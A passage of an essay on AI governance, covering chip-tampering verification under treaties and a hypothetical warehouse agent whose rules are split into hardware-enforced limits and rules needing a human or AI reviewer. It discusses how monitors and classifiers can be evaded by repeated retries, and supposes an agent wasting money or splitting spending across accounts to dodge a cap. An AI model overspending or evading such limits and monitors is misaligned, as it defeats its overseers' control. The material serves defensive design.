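They reply that a state would have to tamper with many chips without anyone noticing. Suppose a secret training run needs 10,000 altered chips, and inspectors have a one in a thousand chance of noticing each alteration. The chance that they notice none is then about 1 in 22,000. This is a good argument against clumsy tampering, but it assumes that each alteration has a separate chance of being discovered. A state that finds a method that leaves no trace can use it on all 10,000 chips. The argument also doesn't apply to a government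 that breaks the agreement openly. Until independent laboratories have spent months attacking such enclosures, they should be only one of several sources of evidence used under a treaty.

### Dividing the work between exact checks and judgement

The warehouse can sort its rules for the agent by what a circuit can compare exactly:

| Rule | What the hardware compares | What still needs judgement |
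|---|---|---|
| The agent may read the stock list but not the payroll files | The requested file with a list | Whether it uses the stock list sensibly |
| It may spend at most 500 euros a day | A running total with a limit | Whether the warehouse needs the parts |
| It may raise a cart's braking setting only with the manufacturer's signature | The signature with a public key | Whether the manufacturer was right to sign |
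| It may not mislead suppliers | Nothing | The whole rule |

The first three rules suit a small separate device like the cart's checker. They limit the damage even when the agent's reasons are bad. For example, an agent that decides to waste money can waste only 500 euros a day. The spending limit has to cover all suppliers and accounts together, or the agent could spend 500 euros through each one.

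For the last rule, the warehouse needs a person or a second AI model to read the agent's messages. NVIDIA uses AI models in Sentry to flag unusual behaviour, and Petrie and Aarne suggest a language model that reviews records of what the AI chips have done. Running this reviewer on protected hardware makes it harder to switch off but doesn't improve its judgement. Petrie and Aarne warn that someone who doesn't mind getting caught could keep changing a forbidden program until an automatic classifier lets it through.

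The reviewer should therefore have the same limited role as the cart's learned detector, which can lower the speed limit but not raise it. The reviewer can block a message, pause the agent or call a person, but it can't add a file to the permitted list or raise the spending limit. In NVIDIA's test, the AI reviewer wrongly approved one request in 416 decisions. At that rate, a reviewer that handles 1,000 requests a day would wrongly approve two or three, and the fixed limits would still apply to those requests.
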